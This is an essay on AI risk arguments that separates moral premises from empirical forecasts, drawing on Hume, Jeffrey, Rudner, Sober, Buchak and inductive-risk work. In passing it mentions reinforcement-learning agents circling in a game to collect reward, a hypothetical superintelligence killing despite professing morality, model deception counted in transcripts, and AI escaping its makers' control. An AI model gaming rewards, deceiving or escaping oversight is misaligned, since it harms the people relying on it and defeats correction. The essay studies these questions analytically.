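# Separating moral premises from empirical forecasts in AI risk positions

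## What counts as a moral premise and what counts as a forecast

Arguments about the risks of artificial intelligence mix claims about what will happen with claims about what matters. An empirical forecast is a claim about what will happen, or how probable it is, and events could show it to be right or wrong. Examples include the claims that AI systems will outperform people at most work by 2040 and that such systems will probably escape their makers' control. A moral premise is a claim about what is good, bad, owed to others or worth risking, and events alone cannot settle it. Certain values often accompany certain forecasts. Someone who cares a great deal about distant generations may also expect a catastrophe, and someone enthusiastic about technology may expect things to go well. Whether values should influence forecasts is a philosophical question, while psychology and the study of forecasting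 can examine whether they do.

### The parts of a position

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, argued on the Lex Fridman podcast that nobody can control a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, forever. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to split this and several hundred other podcast appearances into conclusions and premises, and sorted the premises into five kinds.

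| Kind of premise | What it concerns | Example from the Yampolskiy interview | What could move a dispute about it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definition | How to use a term or classify a case | Controlling a superintelligence permanently is like building a perpetual safety machine | Agreeing on terms |
| Fact | What is true now | Nobody has ever kept a complex software system free of bugs indefinitely | Collecting data |
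| Forecast | What will be true | AI systems will keep improving and eventually modify themselves | Evidence as it accumulates |
| Causal claim | What leads to what | A self-modifying system can store parts of its code elsewhere, which defeats any guarantee about it | Research and critical tests |
| Valuation | What is desirable | Human extinction is unacceptable | Reframing or negotiation |

Yampolskiy's argument, as Koçak and colleagues reconstruct it, does not rely on the valuation. The other premises lead to the empirical conclusion that permanent safety is impossible to guarantee. Justifying a policy, such as a ban on building superintelligence, also requires the premises that extinction is unacceptable and that avoiding the danger is worth giving up any benefits superintelligence would bring.

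Yann LeCun, another computer scientist, argued on the same podcast that the catastrophic risks are overstated and manageable. He expects people to have AI assistants at least as smart as any AI that tries to manipulate them, and thinks these assistants will work like spam filters. He also argues that countermeasures have followed technological breakthroughs throughout history. Koçak and colleagues find that both speakers treat extinction as unacceptable but disagree about how gradually AI will become more capable and whether the world could recover from a failure.

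Speakers also leave valuations unstated more often than other premises. In the podcast corpus, 42.5% of valuations were implicit, compared with about 9% of factual premises and 5% of forecasts. A listener who hears only facts and forecasts may therefore think a policy argument contains no values, when the speaker has treated the values as obvious.

The sorting takes some judgement. This scheme counts the comparison with a perpetual safety machine as a definition, but anyone who accepts it has nearly accepted the empirical claim that control is impossible. Facts and causal claims belong with forecasts, because people use them to estimate probabilities and evidence bears on them in the same way.

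### Credence, p(doom), longtermism and risk attitude

Forecasts of one-off events are usually stated as credences. A credence is a person's degree of belief in a claim, on a scale from 0 to 1. Someone with a credence of 0.2 in an AI catastrophe thinks it is about as likely as drawing the red ball at random from an urn that holds one red ball and four white ones.

P(doom) informally means a person's credence that AI will cause a catastrophe. Speakers differ over what counts as doom, so two people who both say 10% may be forecasting different events. Many writers use the term existential catastrophe, which covers human extinction and any permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects, but this is also too vague to forecast. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, a Forecasting Research Institute project by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, counted either extinction or an "unrecoverable collapse".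 A collapse qualified only if, for at least a million years, the world economy stayed below $1 trillion a year or the population stayed below one million. Many people would call it doom if AI killed six people in ten and the survivors rebuilt, but that would not qualify under this definition.

Longtermism is the moral view that effects on the far future matter greatly, or in strong versions matter most, in deciding what to do now. This view implies nothing about the probability of catastrophe. A longtermist can consistently think that AI is almost certainly harmless and fund work on preventing asteroid impacts instead.

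Risk attitude is the weight a person gives to bad outcomes beyond their probability and severity. For example, someone may accept a certain loss to avoid a gamble with a smaller average loss. A cautious person may buy more fire insurance than a bold one, even if they agree on the chance of a fire.

### Hume's gap and its converse

The classic argument for keeping facts and values apart comes from the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher David Hume. In the closing paragraph of a section of *A Treatise of Human Nature*, he complained that moral writers spend some time describing what *is*, then switch without notice to what *ought* to be. He wrote that the new statements express a different relation, and that the writers should explain how they got there.

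Philosophers usually read Hume as saying that no "ought" follows from "is" alone, meaning that no set of purely factual premises entails a conclusion about what is good or what anyone should do. Some call this Hume's Law. Scholars dispute whether Hume meant anything so general, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hume's Moral Philosophy* explains. On one rival reading, Hume meant only that people first discover virtue and vice through feeling and could not do so by reasoning alone. Someone who already has moral concepts could then draw moral conclusions from facts, as Hume often did. The general thesis also rests on an assumption Hume did not argue for, that purely factual statements are never themselves evaluative.

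In one argument common in AI policy, a fact seems to settle a moral question. If no government can halt AI development, then it is false that any government ought to halt it, because "ought" implies "can". Sober, in *Evidence and Value Freedom*, notes that defenders of Hume can reply that the denial of an "ought" is not itself an "ought". This matters in practice because, even if stopping AI is impossible and nobody therefore has a duty to stop it, it does not follow that anybody should build it, or build it quickly.

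The argument that superintelligence is coming anyway, so we should get there first, makes the common error of inferring an "ought" from an "is", ignoring the gap Hume identified between them. People worried about AI make the same error when they argue that development must stop because there is a 10% chance of catastrophe. Both arguments may be repairable, but only by stating a moral premise, which an opponent can then reject.

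The converse gap gets less discussion. No "is" follows from an "ought" alone, so we can't conclude that something will or won't happen just because it would be terrible, unjust or wonderful. Bernard Davis, a Harvard bacteriologist, gave this error its present name in *The moralistic fallacy* (1978). He was responding to calls to restrict research into human behavioural genetics because the findings might harm the cause of racial justice. Davis argued that closing off a field for moral reasons fixes what people know about it, and so amounts to an attempt to derive an "is" from an "ought". He wanted the case for justice to rest on moral conviction, so that no finding in genetics could upset it.

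Davis used the term "moralistic fallacy" when writing about forbidden research, but it now covers the simpler mistake of inferring that a claim is false because its truth would be unwelcome. People arguing about AI can make this mistake in either direction. One person reasons that halting AI would block new medicines that might have saved millions of lives, so the dangers must be exaggerated. Another reasons that extinction would be the worst possible outcome, so its probability cannot be negligible.

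Deduction is too strict a standard for forecasting, which relies on evidence that raises or lowers probabilities. Sober therefore extends the gap to evidence. He argues that a factual claim and a moral claim have no evidential bearing on each other unless the background assumptions include a further moral claim, as they often do. Suppose a competent and well-meaning doctor gives patients a drug only if she thinks it is safe. If the drug is safe, her patients are more likely to benefit. Evidence of this kind is symmetric, so the good consequences of her belief are evidence that the drug is safe. But Sober argues that nobody can learn anything new from this connection, because judging that the doctor does well to believe the drug is safe already requires some estimate of how likely it is to be safe.

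*Ethical Evidence* disputes even this much separation, arguing that there are no grounds for denying that ethical propositions can play any evidential role that empirical ones play. If that is right, the converse gap still holds for deduction, so moral premises alone cannot entail a forecast, but they could count as evidence for or against one.

### When a precaution is worth its cost

Every decision about a risk has to bring a forecast and a valuation together somewhere, and meteorologists have the simplest rule for doing it. Palmer and Richardson (2014), in *Decisions, decisions…!*, describe a user of weather forecasts who can pay a cost c for a precaution that fully prevents a loss L. Taking the precaution costs c whatever the weather does. Going without it costs L with probability p and nothing otherwise, which is pL on average. The precaution is worth taking when pL is greater than c,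 or in other words when

p > c/L.

The threshold is 10% if the loss is ten times the cost of the precaution, and 0.1% if it is a thousand times the cost.

The forecast affects the decision only through the probability p, and people with different things at stake can use the same p. Richardson's *Predictability and economic value* collects estimates of c/L, the cost of protection divided by the loss it would prevent, from earlier studies: 0.03 for drying raisins and 0.125 for gritting roads in winter. If each faces a 5% chance of the weather they fear, the raisin grower should protect the crop and the road crew should stay at home, though both have read the forecast correctly.

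The same holds for AI. Suppose two people agree that some development has a 1% chance of ending in catastrophe, and that a delay would prevent it. One counts only people now alive, highly values the cures and wealth that the delay would postpone, and judges the catastrophe to be ten times as bad as the delay. The other is a longtermist who also counts all future generations and judges it to be a thousand times as bad. The first should oppose the delay and the second should support it, even though they agree about the future of AI.

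However, c/L is partly empirical. How much a delay would cost is partly an economic forecast, and whether it would work is a causal question. Richardson's more general version of the rule replaces L with the part of the loss that the precaution can prevent. If a delay would avert only half the loss, the threshold doubles, from 10% to 20% in the first case above. Two people with the same values and the same p(doom) can therefore disagree about a pause because one thinks other countries would ignore it.

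Attitude to risk also changes the threshold. Richardson scores outcomes by their utility, a measure of how good they are for the person deciding, with 1 for no expense and 0 for the full loss. The threshold is then 1 minus the utility of paying for the precaution. When the loss is ten times the cost, someone who cares only about average expense gives paying a utility of 0.9 and acts at 10%. A more cautious person might give it 0.95 and act at 5%. Richardson includes caution in the utilities, whereas risk-weighted theories treat it as a separate quantity. On either approach, the cautious person acts at a lower probability without believing the event is any more likely.

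The weather rule minimises average expense over many occasions, but extinction happens at most once and has no market price. Utilities also help with this problem, because Richardson's method requires only that people say whether they would rather accept a given outcome for certain or gamble between the best and worst outcomes at stated odds. Their answers yield a threshold for a single decision. The comparison is still hard, and the rule will be of little use to people who find it meaningless to weigh extinction against anything.

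People can also differ on p and agree on policy. One member of the sceptical group in the Forecasting Research Institute project thought the policy response should be the same for a 1% and a 25% chance of 60% of humanity dying, since "both forecasts easily cross the threshold of being 'too damn high'". This holds if the threshold is 0.1%, because even a 1% forecast is ten times the probability needed to justify the precaution.

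The remark holds only for cheap precautions. The rule justifies spending up to 1% of the loss if the forecast is 1%, and up to 25% if the forecast is 25%. Two people with those forecasts could agree on safety testing and still disagree about a worldwide moratorium. We can therefore infer little about whether people share a forecast from their agreement on a policy, unless we also know what the policy costs.

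### What a forecast is worth if values shaped it

A forecast is useful to other people to the extent that different evidence would have changed it. If someone's fear of extinction or hope for AI's benefits would have led them to much the same p(doom) on almost any evidence, the number mostly reflects that fear or hope. Agreement among forecasters who share the same values would also be weaker confirmation, since those values may have biased all their estimates in the same direction.

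The stakes can also be counted twice. Suppose a minister's values justify paying for a precaution only if the probability of a loss is at least 1%, and the evidence supports 0.5%. A forecaster alarmed by the size of the loss reports 2%. The minister weighs this figure against the same loss and pays for a precaution that was not worth the money. If the evidence supports 2% but an enthusiast reports 0.5%, the minister rejects a precaution that was worth paying for. The minister cannot correct either error without knowing how much of the reported number came from the evidence.

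Philosophers disagree about how far moral premises can be separated from forecasts. On the strictest view, values should influence decisions about what to do but never the probabilities. Others hold that high stakes can properly change how much evidence a person needs before believing or asserting something. Some object that "catastrophe" and "alignment" cannot be defined without value judgements, so a forecast using these terms would involve values before anyone gave it a number. Values may also enter earlier, through the choice of which questions to study and who studies them. Some critics argue that beliefs about AI risk arose in particular communities with particular hopes and fears, and that this is reason enough to distrust them.

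## The case for keeping values out of the forecast

Separationists hold the strictest view. They want forecasters to report only how probable an event is and to let the people who act on the forecast judge how much it matters. Jeffrey (1956) argued for this division of labour in science in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*. He was answering Richard Rudner, who held that scientists must make value judgements because they accept hypotheses on incomplete evidence.

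### One probability for many decisions

Jeffrey imagines testing a sample from a batch of polio vaccine and finding no active virus, and testing a sample from a batch of roller-skate ball bearings and finding no defects. Suppose the results make it equally probable that each batch is good. A buyer could reasonably take the ball bearings and refuse the vaccine, because a mistake about the vaccine would be much worse. This seems to support Rudner, since only the stakes differ.

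Jeffrey replied that the hypothesis "this vaccine is free from active polio virus" contains nothing about what the vaccine is for. A physician may want it for children and a veterinarian for pet monkeys, and the same probability could be high enough for the monkeys but too low for the children. A scientist who accepts or rejects the hypothesis will therefore fail one of them. Applying the physician's standard to everyone would be wrong for anyone with less at stake. Jeffrey concluded that the scientist should give both the same probability and let each apply their own utilities.

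Forecasts about AI have an even wider range of users. The probability that a new model will help someone build a weapon matters to the company releasing it, to legislators and to insurers. If a forecaster doubles that probability to protect the public, the insurer will charge the wrong premium.

Jeffrey admitted that his view had serious difficulties. It requires a theory of how probable a given body of evidence makes a hypothesis, and he did not think he had a satisfactory one. It also bears little resemblance to ordinary science, since textbooks present Maxwell's equations of electromagnetism as laws, without probabilities. That mismatch hardly matters for AI risk, where people already state their forecasts as probabilities. The lack of a satisfactory theory is a bigger problem than it was for vaccines, because nobody can test a sample of superintelligences. A separationist can recommend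 reporting a range when the evidence doesn't support a single number, but the forecaster must still decide how wide to make it.

### Whether the consequences of a belief can be evidence for it

Jeffrey's argument is about who should do which job. Sober asks whether we could learn anything about probabilities from values. He grants that scientists' values influence their work, and that scientific inference depends on norms about what makes a test good or an explanation weak. His claim is therefore narrower than the ideal of value-free science, which most specialists now reject, according to Brown's *For Values in Science*.

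Sober's example of a well-meaning doctor, who prescribes a drug only if she thinks it is safe, shows that the good or bad consequences of believing something can sometimes be evidence about whether it is true. But he also considers a person, described by the philosopher William James, whose belief in God saves them from despair. This benefit is no evidence that God exists. To find how the two cases differ, Sober assigns a utility to each combination of belief and fact.

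| | The claim is true | The claim is false |
|---|---|---|
| The person believes it | w | x |
| The person does not believe it | y | z |

Let p be the probability that the claim is true. Believing it has the higher expected utility when

wp + x(1 − p) > yp + z(1 − p),

which rearranges to (w − y)p > (z − x)(1 − p). If believing the claim is better than not believing it when it is true, then w − y is positive, and dividing gives

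p/(1 − p) > (z − x)/(w − y).

The left-hand side is the odds that the claim is true. Suppose that giving patients a safe drug is worth 10, giving them an unsafe one is worth −90, and withholding the drug is worth 0. The odds must then exceed 90/10, or 9 to 1, so p must be above 90%. If we know these utilities and learn that the doctor does better to believe the drug is safe, we can infer that it is more than 90% likely to be safe.

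Suppose that, for James's believer, faith is worth 5 whether or not God exists, and lack of faith is worth 0. The right-hand side is then −5/5, or −1. Odds can't be negative, so the inequality holds for every value of p, and we can't infer anything about God from it.

Sober argues that ethical judgements about the consequences of a belief can't give us new information about how likely it is to be true, even in the doctor's case, where ethics may seem to provide evidence about pharmacology. Either we need information about a claim's probability to judge whether believing it has better consequences, or we don't. If we need it, as the doctor does, the ethical judgement can't add to the information we already had about the probability. If we don't, as with James's believer, the judgement has no implications for the probability.

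Sober allows one imaginary exception. If an infallible guru told us which action was best and what each outcome was worth, we could work backwards to a probability we did not know. Moral traditions might play a similar role, since an old taboo can preserve knowledge of a danger that nobody remembers, but a taboo is informative in this way only if past experience of the danger shaped it. Nobody has experience of superintelligence, so moral traditions can't tell us how likely its dangers are.

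Moral decisions therefore depend on factual judgments, but not the reverse. As Sober puts it, "Moral ignoramuses can assess the weight of evidence". For example, people can find out whether a drug is safe without any opinion on whether doctors should withhold unsafe drugs, but they can't responsibly decide whether to prescribe it without some idea of its safety.

### What a policy preference reveals

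The same reasoning applies to preferences about AI policy. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has compared launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it, counting only the interests of people who already exist. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, assumes that these people have 40 years left to live on average without superintelligence, and would have about 1,400 if it succeeded and ended ageing. If x is the probability that the launch kills everyone at once, launching increases their life expectancy when

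(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

or when x is below about 97%.

Suppose a woman accepts these assumptions, cares only about the life expectancy of existing people, and would still rather never launch. We can infer that her credence in annihilation is above 97%, but nothing more about AI. If a thousand people share her values and her preference, we should ask what evidence led them to such high credences rather than count their opposition to the launch as additional evidence that it would be deadly.

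This kind of inference is easy to get wrong. If the woman expects success to raise average remaining life to only 60 years, the threshold falls to 33%. If she also cares about future generations, she may oppose the launch at a much lower risk. Or she may be choosing between launching now and launching in five years, after more safety research, so opposing a launch now doesn't imply a credence above 97%. Bostrom added in the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that he would not argue that counting only existing people is the correct moral stance. The 97% is therefore a threshold that follows from certain assumptions, not his forecast or his overall view of acceptable risk.

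### Where caution belongs

Many people feel that a possible catastrophe calls for caution. A separationist, who doesn't let caution raise the probability, has to say where else it should go. One suggestion is to assume the worst. Under the minimax rule, which the statistician Abraham Wald studied, people choose whatever makes their largest possible risk as small as possible. Wald proved that, under weak conditions, someone who assigned the probabilities least favourable to themselves would make the same choice.

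Jeffrey objected that people dislike different outcomes, so each person who followed the rule would treat the world as the worst possible one for them. Someone who most fears extinction would have to assume that AI is deadly, while someone who most fears that a sick child will die waiting for a cure would have to assume that AI is safe and that delay is deadly. If caution belonged in beliefs, these two people should make opposite forecasts from the same evidence. Jeffrey accepted that it is sometimes wise to *act* with maximum caution, but said that nobody had a good account of when.

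The philosopher Lara Buchak found a more moderate place for caution in *Risk and Rationality*. Ordinary expected utility multiplies the utility of each outcome by its probability. With two outcomes, this is the same as starting with the utility of the worse one and adding the improvement offered by the better one, multiplied by the probability q of getting it. Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility replaces q with a weight r(q):

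value = u(worse) + r(q) × [u(better) − u(worse)].

If r(q) = q, this is ordinary expected utility. A cautious person gives the possible improvement less weight than its probability, for example by using r(q) = q².

Suppose that catastrophe has a utility of 0, a good outcome has a utility of 1, and the chance of catastrophe is 5%. The expected utility is 0.95. The cautious person values the same gamble at 0.95², or 0.9025. Someone who maximised expected utility would value it at 0.9025 only if they thought the chance of catastrophe was 9.75%. An observer who saw only this decision could not tell whether the person was cautious or more pessimistic.

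A second decision can help distinguish caution from a higher credence. Suppose there is a 5% chance that regulators will withdraw an AI product. A share in its maker pays 1 if the product stays on sale and 0 otherwise, while a share in a rival pays 1 only if regulators withdraw it. The cautious investor values the maker's share at 0.95², or 0.9025, as if the chance of withdrawal were 9.75%. But the same investor values the rival's share at 0.05², or 0.0025, as if the chance were 0.25%. No single credence can explain both prices if the investor maximises expected utility. A credence of 5% combined with caution explains both. Armendt's *On Risk and Rationality* describes the risk function in Buchak's theory as modifying the weight that a probability receives in a decision, while the probability remains the person's degree of belief.

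Caution also makes it harder to infer credences from policies. If the woman in Bostrom's example weights probabilities by squaring them, and treats the 40 years as certain, she will favour launching only if (1 − x)² × 1,400 exceeds 40. The threshold falls from 97% to about 83%. She could therefore refuse to launch even if her credence were 85%, and we would overestimate her pessimism if we ignored her attitude to risk.

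Pettigrew (2022), in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, describes eight climbers on one rope who agree on how likely a fall is, how bad an injury would be and how much they want to reach the summit. Five want to continue and three want to turn back, because their attitudes to risk differ. In the same way, people who agree on every forecast and on the value of every outcome can still disagree about whether to build superintelligence.

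Pettigrew also shows that caution can count against preventing extinction. In his model, humanity has a 1 in 100,000 chance of a very long and happy future and a 1 in 10 million chance of a miserable one that is just as long and as bad as the happy one is good. Preventing extinction raises both chances by the same proportion. Under ordinary expected utility, the happy future counts for a hundred times as much as the miserable one, so preventing extinction is worthwhile. Under the risk-averse weighting r(q) = q², the weight of the happy future shrinks to 1 in 10 billion, while the weight of the miserable one doubles to about 1 in 5 million. Pettigrew finds that sufficiently cautious people with these values should prefer extinction to come sooner.

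He leaves open whether to accept this conclusion or reject the moral assumptions behind it. A cautious person could also try to prevent the miserable future directly. But the example creates a problem for anyone who wants to raise their estimate of the probability of extinction to be on the safe side, since caution may favour a higher or lower estimate depending on what else they value.

### Other people's values as evidence

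Forecasters can't ignore values altogether, because what people value affects what they do. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, points out that if designers can give a superintelligence the goal they choose, we can predict something about its behaviour from who builds it and what they want. Values also affect how much risk people will take. According to *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*, selfish actors who value their own survival should be willing to take greater risks with AI than would be rational for humanity as a whole.

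Suppose a forecaster learns that the head of an AI company wants to live long enough to benefit from superintelligence and cares very little about future generations. This is a reason to raise the probability that the company will launch a dangerous system. A forecaster who admires these priorities and one who finds them appalling should raise it by the same amount. If the head of the company makes her own forecast, she should treat her values only as evidence about what the company will do, as any other forecaster who knew about them would.

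The values that AI systems express can be evidence too. Kirgis (2025), in *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, gave models from most major developers questions based on moral foundations theory, the psychologist Jonathan Haidt's account of the concerns behind people's moral judgements. The models relied on different foundations from one another and from a nationally representative sample of people, and the differences grew with the models' capabilities. Survey answers may not reliably predict what a model will do when acting on its own, but forecasters can investigate whether they do without deciding which foundations are right.

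### Whether moral truth would move a superintelligence

A harder case for the separationist comes from metaethics, the study of what moral claims are and whether any are true. *Bostrom on Superintelligence 1* (2014), a post on the blog Philosophical Disquisitions, describes the objection that some true beliefs may necessarily motivate anyone who holds them. If moral beliefs work this way, a sufficiently intelligent AI might discover what is right and want to do it. Alignment, the problem of giving AI systems suitable goals, would then be much easier than many people fear.

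In *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, Dung sets out a version of the argument from Olle Häggström. It assumes that there are objective moral truths (moral realism), that a superintelligence could know them, and that anyone who sincerely judges that they ought to do something is motivated to do it (moral internalism). Together these premises seem to imply that a superintelligence would be motivated to act morally.

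Dung reports that 65% of metaethics specialists in a 2020 survey of philosophers accepted or leaned towards realism, and 41% accepted or leaned towards internalism. If the two views were independent, about 27% would hold both. Dung notes that realists are more likely to reject internalism, so the real figure is probably lower.

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis conflicts with the argument's conclusion. It holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, so a brilliant planner could have the sole aim of counting the grains of sand on an island. Hume's view that beliefs can't motivate anyone without a desire would support the thesis, but Bostrom argues that the thesis doesn't depend on it. An AI might have moral beliefs but also other desires strong enough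 to override them, or be very intelligent without having any moral beliefs. It might even lack anything that works like a human belief or desire. *The Domain of Orthogonality* argues that self-motivating moral truths would still rule out a large share of the possible combinations of goals and intelligence.

Dung's own reply grants even a strong form of internalism. He considers an amoralist, such as a professor who writes excellent papers on ethics but has no inclination to behave ethically. Internalists don't usually deny that such people exist, but they say the professor's statements about what one ought to do aren't genuine moral judgements, because the motivation is missing. A superintelligence could say that killing is wrong and then kill everyone, and internalism would imply only that it hadn't sincerely judged killing to be wrong. This seems to defeat the argument as stated, since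 internalism alone gives no reason to expect a superintelligence to make sincere moral judgements.

The orthogonality thesis is about what is possible, however, and a forecast also requires some idea of what is likely. Dung discusses the philosopher Peter Railton's suggestion that learning to respond to moral considerations and learning to respond to evidence may depend on each other, so that highly capable systems would tend to acquire both. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) makes the related argument that language models absorb human values along with human knowledge when they learn to imitate human writing. On the other side, Dung points to reinforcement learning, which trains a system to maximise a reward its designers specify. Such systems can become highly skilled at pursuing pointless rewards, and some have learned to collect points in a video game by circling indefinitely.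 He leaves open whether the broad abilities of a superintelligence could also develop under almost any reward.

Experiments on how AI systems learn can help settle these disagreements, and running them requires no view about right and wrong. The metaethical premises don't include such a view either, but someone who accepts them still needs a moral premise to conclude that a *moral* superintelligence would be *safe*. As Dung notes, a morally adequate superintelligence might cause human extinction if extinction were morally good. This possibility should worry someone who thinks it would be right to replace humanity with a larger population of happier beings, but not someone who thinks killing people is always wrong.

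In this case a moral premise can legitimately change a forecast. Sober's dilemma doesn't rule this out, because it concerns the consequences of believing a claim. Here the forecaster predicts that an agent will do what is right, so her forecast depends on what she thinks is right. The size of the effect depends on how plausible the metaethical argument is. If a forecaster gives a 10% chance that moral truth will guide a superintelligence, and her moral views affect her forecast only in that case, they can change her probability of extinction by at most 10 percentage points.

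This reasoning may also lower a longtermist's forecast of extinction. If she thinks extinction would be a terrible wrong, she should expect a morally motivated superintelligence to avoid causing it. She might still want to prepare in case the metaethical argument is mistaken. A contributor to *Superintelligence 9*, an online discussion of Bostrom's work, is inclined to accept a version of the argument but recommends proceeding "as if" the orthogonality thesis were true, because the argument is uncertain and the potential risks are serious. A separationist can agree with this advice, since people can act cautiously without changing their credence.

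## Whether high stakes should change what one believes or says

Separationists let stakes influence decisions but not probabilities. But people arguing about AI often don't state probabilities. They say that AI will probably be safe, or that it may well kill us, and they have to decide when the evidence is good enough to say so. Some philosophers argue that this decision depends on the consequences of being wrong. Some argue that these consequences can also affect what a person knows or should believe, even if they never say it.

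### How much evidence is enough

Inductive risk covers the chance of accepting a false hypothesis or rejecting a true one, and the consequences of each error. In *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, Rudner (1953) argued that scientists can't manage this risk without making value judgements. He thought the usual arguments for this conclusion, that scientists choose their topics and have human biases, were weak. His opponents could reply that choosing a topic comes before the science and that biases are faults to correct. Rudner wanted to show that even a perfect scientist would have to make value judgements.

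Rudner began from the premise that scientists accept and reject hypotheses. Evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis, so anyone who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough, and how strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. He contrasted a possibly poisonous drug with a batch of belt buckles, much as Jeffrey later contrasted a vaccine with ball bearings. Rudner also wondered how sure the Manhattan Project scientists had needed to be that the first atomic explosion wouldn't start an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they had consciously considered the question.

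Suppose a forecaster must either assert or deny that a danger is real. Let p be the probability that it is real, A the cost of a false alarm and M the cost of missing a real danger. Asserting the danger costs (1 − p)A on average, and denying it costs pM. Asserting it is therefore better when (1 − p)A < pM, or

p > A/(A + M).

If missing a danger is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the forecaster should assert the danger whenever its probability is above 1%. If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold is 50%. In *Inductive risk* (2022), Dressel derives a more general version of the threshold that also counts the consequences of being right. In that version, A is how much better it is to avoid a false claim than to make it, and M is how much better it is to make a true claim than to miss it.

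This is the meteorologists' rule in another form. A needless precaution wastes the c spent on it. Skipping a necessary one results in a net loss of L − c, because the person suffers the loss L but saves c. These sum to L, so the threshold is c/L.

The threshold depends only on how bad the two errors are relative to each other, so it stays at 1% even if both become a thousand times worse. We therefore can't tell from high stakes alone whether to demand more or less evidence of danger.

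### Two sentences about AI

Someone with a credence of 10% in catastrophe could honestly say either "AI will probably be safe" or "AI may well kill us", although the two sound like opposing forecasts. "Probably" requires only a probability above a half, and "may well" has no agreed minimum. Suppose listeners will relax if they hear the first sentence and take precautions if they hear the second. A speaker with this credence who thinks a missed danger is 99 times as bad as a false alarm should choose the second, because on that view a warning is justified at any probability above 1%. A speaker with the same credence who thinks it is only four times as bad should choose the first, because the threshold is then 20%. The two will seem to disagree about how likely catastrophe is, but they differ only over how much worse a missed danger is than a false alarm.

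A false alarm about AI could lead to deaths if it delayed medical advances that AI would have made possible, so high stakes don't always favour the more alarming statement, even though extinction is so bad. Extinction can't be undone, which is a reason to give it extra weight, but the deaths of people whom earlier cures would have saved can't be undone either.

In medicine, high stakes sometimes lower the standard of evidence. Douglas argues in *Values in Science* that we should often accept a new treatment on weaker evidence if the disease is usually fatal and has no treatment than if it is mild. A dying patient might likewise accept less evidence that AI is safe, while someone more concerned about future generations might demand much more. Arguing for either standard requires a moral premise about whose losses count and a forecast of how large those losses would be.

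The same problem arises in Rudner's example of the atomic bomb. As Dressel notes, everyone could agree that an uncontrollable chain reaction would be terrible, but people disagreed about whether it would be good to have a working bomb. Their values might therefore have led them to disagree about how much evidence of safety the scientists needed before the test.

### Choices inside research

Rudner focused mainly on the final step, when a scientist accepts a conclusion. Douglas's *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000) extends Rudner's argument to earlier choices, using studies of whether dioxins, a group of industrial pollutants, cause cancer in rats.

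Researchers first choose a level of statistical significance, which determines how large a difference between exposed and unexposed rats they will count as a real effect. A stricter standard produces fewer false positives but more false negatives. False positives lead to excessive regulation, which is costly for industry, and false negatives lead to weak regulation, which harms public health. A larger study would reduce both errors, but a two-year study of only 200 rats cost about $3 million in the 1990s.

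Researchers then have to classify what they see. In 1978, toxicologists at Dow Chemical published a study of dioxin that became central to regulating the chemical. Pathologists who later examined the same slides of rat livers counted different numbers of tumours. In 1990, the paper industry asked seven pathologists to re-examine the slides, and they settled their disagreements by majority vote. Their lower estimate of the risk led Maine to relax its rules. Douglas argues that pathologists who must classify a borderline growth should consider which mistake would be worse.

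Pathologists can often avoid this problem by not knowing which rats received the chemical, because their errors then tend to affect treated and untreated rats equally. But at the higher doses, the livers showed other signs of poisoning that the pathologists could recognise, and most of the borderline growths were in the rats given those doses.

Researchers who agree on the classification may still disagree about what it shows. The rats given the lowest dose didn't have significantly more cancer than the unexposed rats. Some scientists took this as evidence that low doses are harmless. Others pointed out that a study with 50 rats in each group can't detect an increase of one case in a hundred.

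Suppose AI researchers read 100 transcripts of a model's behaviour and find 10 clear cases of deception and 15 that could be either deception or honest mistakes. The rate of deception is 25% if they count all the borderline cases and 10% if they count none. A researcher worried about catastrophe might prefer the higher figure, and one worried about needless delay might prefer the lower one. But they could report both figures and explain how they got them. Readers could then apply their own values, which they can't do if they see only one number.

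Douglas doesn't say that values are evidence. In her view, they can help decide how much evidence is enough, but they can't replace it.

### Whether forecasters can avoid the choice

Jeffrey replied to Rudner that scientists should assign probabilities and leave others to decide what to accept. Rudner had already considered this reply, and argued that a scientist who determines that the probability of a hypothesis is p has accepted another hypothesis, that its probability is p. The scientist must still decide whether the evidence for this second hypothesis is strong enough, and that decision requires values too.

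This seems to confuse having a credence with accepting a claim about the probability. A woman can be 10% confident that it will rain without accepting the hypothesis that the probability of rain is 10%. If she thinks the evidence is equally likely to support a probability of 5% or 15%, she can average them to get 10% without accepting either. Hatchwell's *Individual values and inductive risk* also defends Jeffrey by appealing to theories of rational belief.

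As Rudner's reply highlights, Jeffrey's forecasters must still decide when to stop investigating and publish a number. The stakes can properly influence whether they publish today or spend another month checking, but this doesn't mean the stakes should change the number they publish.

The philosopher Isaac Levi agreed that scientists accept hypotheses, but he distinguished deciding what to believe from deciding how to act. He thought that someone who only wants to know the truth can apply the same standards of evidence whatever the practical consequences. A chemist could believe that a drug is safe and still refuse to sell it before another test. Likewise, an AI researcher could believe that a model is harmless and still keep it off the internet.

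However, telling others what we believe is also an action. Douglas argues that scientists expect the public to believe them and act on what they say, so they have a duty not to be reckless or negligent when they speak. Levi could be right about belief and Douglas about assertion. The researcher who believes that a model is harmless may need more evidence before saying so publicly, since thousands of companies might then install the model. But if she says anything about its safety, she should still say what she believes.

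Betz (2013), in *In defence of the value free ideal*, suggests that scientists can keep inductive risk low by weakening their claims until the evidence establishes them beyond reasonable doubt. If they don't know whether dioxin has a safe dose, they can report what follows if it does and what follows if it doesn't. Betz's main example is the guidance for authors at the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which distinguishes six states of knowledge. When scientists understand a process poorly, they should say so. When they know more, they might give the direction of a change, then its order of magnitude, then a range. They should give a probability or a full distribution only with better evidence.

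Betz quotes an objection from Douglas's 2009 book on science and policy that a statement of uncertainty may itself be mistaken, and that deciding this further uncertainty is unimportant "is always a moral judgment". Betz replies that scientists can keep weakening the claim until it is as secure as the claim that coal burns. Like every empirical claim, that one could conceivably be wrong, but no policymaker worries about it.

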